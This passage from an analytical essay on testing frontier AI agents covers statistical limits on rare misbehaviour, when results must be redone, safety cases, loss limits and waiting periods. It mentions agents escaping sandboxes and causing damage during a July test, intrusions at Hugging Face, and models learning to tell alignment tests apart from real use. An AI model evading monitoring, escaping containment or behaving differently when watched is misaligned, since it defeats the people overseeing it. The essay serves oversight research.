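| The high-budget score is right | 14 hours | 4.4 months |
| The high-budget score is also half the true value | 28 hours | 1.5 months |

The first row suggests testing again next year, and the last row suggests testing again in about six weeks. Even six weeks may be too long. The latest models AISI tested scored higher still with more than 100 million tokens, and the top of METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate. An underestimate that large here would mean the models are already past the threshold.

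The same reasoning applies to behaviour. After 3,000 clean runs, an attempt rate of 0.1% is still plausible. Multiplying it by five, the upper end of OpenAI's usual forecasting error, gives 0.5%, or one expected attempt in 200 runs. A developer that could not tolerate even one could then allow only 200 more runs. If separate safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the limit rises to 20,000 runs. With OpenAI's worst error, a factor of 21, the limit falls to about 48 runs without safeguards and 4,800 with them.

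These numbers are deliberately pessimistic, and the agent's true rate may be zero. Still, a clean test by itself justifies little when one event would be unacceptable. Permission to run the agent depends mostly on the safeguards, so testers have to test those too. A single configuration mistake can disable them for every run at once.

Developers can weaken a margin by reinterpreting it when a result comes close. To prevent this, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers set warning levels below the final threshold and commit in advance to what each will trigger. The proposal is for biological risk but would work equally well for agents. Partial evidence then counts in favour of stricter precautions, and the developer has to justify doing nothing. In the example, a warning level of 10 hours would already have been passed at the higher budget.

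### When an old result stops counting

A clean result covers the set-up that produced it. These changes should void it, at least in part:

| Change | What may differ | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or later training checkpoint | Both skill and willingness | Everything, starting with the barest harness anyone uses |
| More compute per run | Agents reach longer tasks and have more time to look for workarounds | Capability tests at the new budget, and the tests with impossible tasks |
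| New tools, logins or internet access | New routes out of the task | A check of what each tool can reach, then tests with a decoy there |
| More agents, or shared memory | One discovery can spread | Group tests and tests with a planted message |
| Changed harness or system prompt | Willingness, sometimes by a large factor | Propensity tests with old and new versions side by side |

Two more triggers don't depend on changes by the developer. One is a date, because attackers and users find better ways to use a model even when it hasn't changed. The other is someone else's incident, such as the one that led Anthropic to search its own records.

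Rerunning every test after each small edit would be impractical, and teams would soon ignore a rule that required it. They are more likely to keep following a rule under release deadlines if a short set of tests runs automatically after every change and the full set runs only for a new model, a much larger budget or a failed short test.

### How much a decision can rest on tests

METR and AISI both think better measurement is a sound basis for decisions. METR considers regularly assessing a whole company much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. AISI argues that evaluators need to report capability as a curve over compute for the results to inform decisions rather than mislead.

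Mowshowitz is more sceptical. In a November post on Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. In December, Mowshowitz added in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities in ways nobody was considering, and that expecting it to do only the things on some list is a bad premise.

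OpenAI's experience with mathematics shows that regular testing can detect new abilities without giving warning of them. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, so it saw the breakthroughs as soon as they came. But the results arrived one after another as soon as OpenAI upgraded the model, so the tests gave no warning. Pachocki concedes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Detecting an ability only once it has arrived is fine when the result is a proof, but if an agent can break out of its sandbox, the test that reveals this may also be the first escape.

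Repeated tests can also become less useful as models improve. METR's *Notes* describes work from November in which AI investigators explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Scores on an alignment test repeated every quarter could therefore keep improving while the forecasts based on them get worse.

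The other weakness is access, since a company in METR's pilot could withdraw silently at any point before approving its non-public information for the report. The public therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer disclosure standards.

METR and AISI are right that when testers have defined a behaviour, measuring how often it occurs is better than guessing. But the sceptics have the better argument about behaviour nobody has thought to test for. A reasonable developer would use clean results to decide how large the next step should be, and choose containment that would still work if the forecast were badly wrong.

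### Safety cases, limits and waiting periods

OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a stated use. Its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to attack each other's safety cases, and to do so by the time a model is first used. The timing matters because the July agents did their damage long before any release review.

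Writing a case makes a team state what it is relying on. The case for ExploitGym would have had to include the claim that agents could not reach each other or the internet, and a reviewer asked to disprove that claim would probably have started with the package service the agents all shared. The weak point is that a company may review its own case, with reviewers who face the same deadline as the people who wrote it.

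Pachocki also proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until they can monitor models better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. One is that reinforcement learning improves a model without changing its loss. According to IT之家, a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards teach models to chase scores. Kaplan prefers a mixture that includes capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the company.

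Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with exemptions for safety and security work, and says it has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the run's original date, and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety.

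The delays in noticing past incidents give a rough idea of what a waiting period could catch. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the first intrusion at Hugging Face, so even a 14-day wait would have been long enough to notice it. Anthropic took about three months to find its April incidents and seven to find the one from January, so a 90-day wait would have missed at least the January one. Waiting helps only if somebody reads the logs during that time. It also wouldn't have prevented the July attack, which happened during the kind of testing a waiting period is meant to allow time for. A waiting period would be more useful if developers published a forecast of the model's misbehaviour on the first day and the observed rates on the last.
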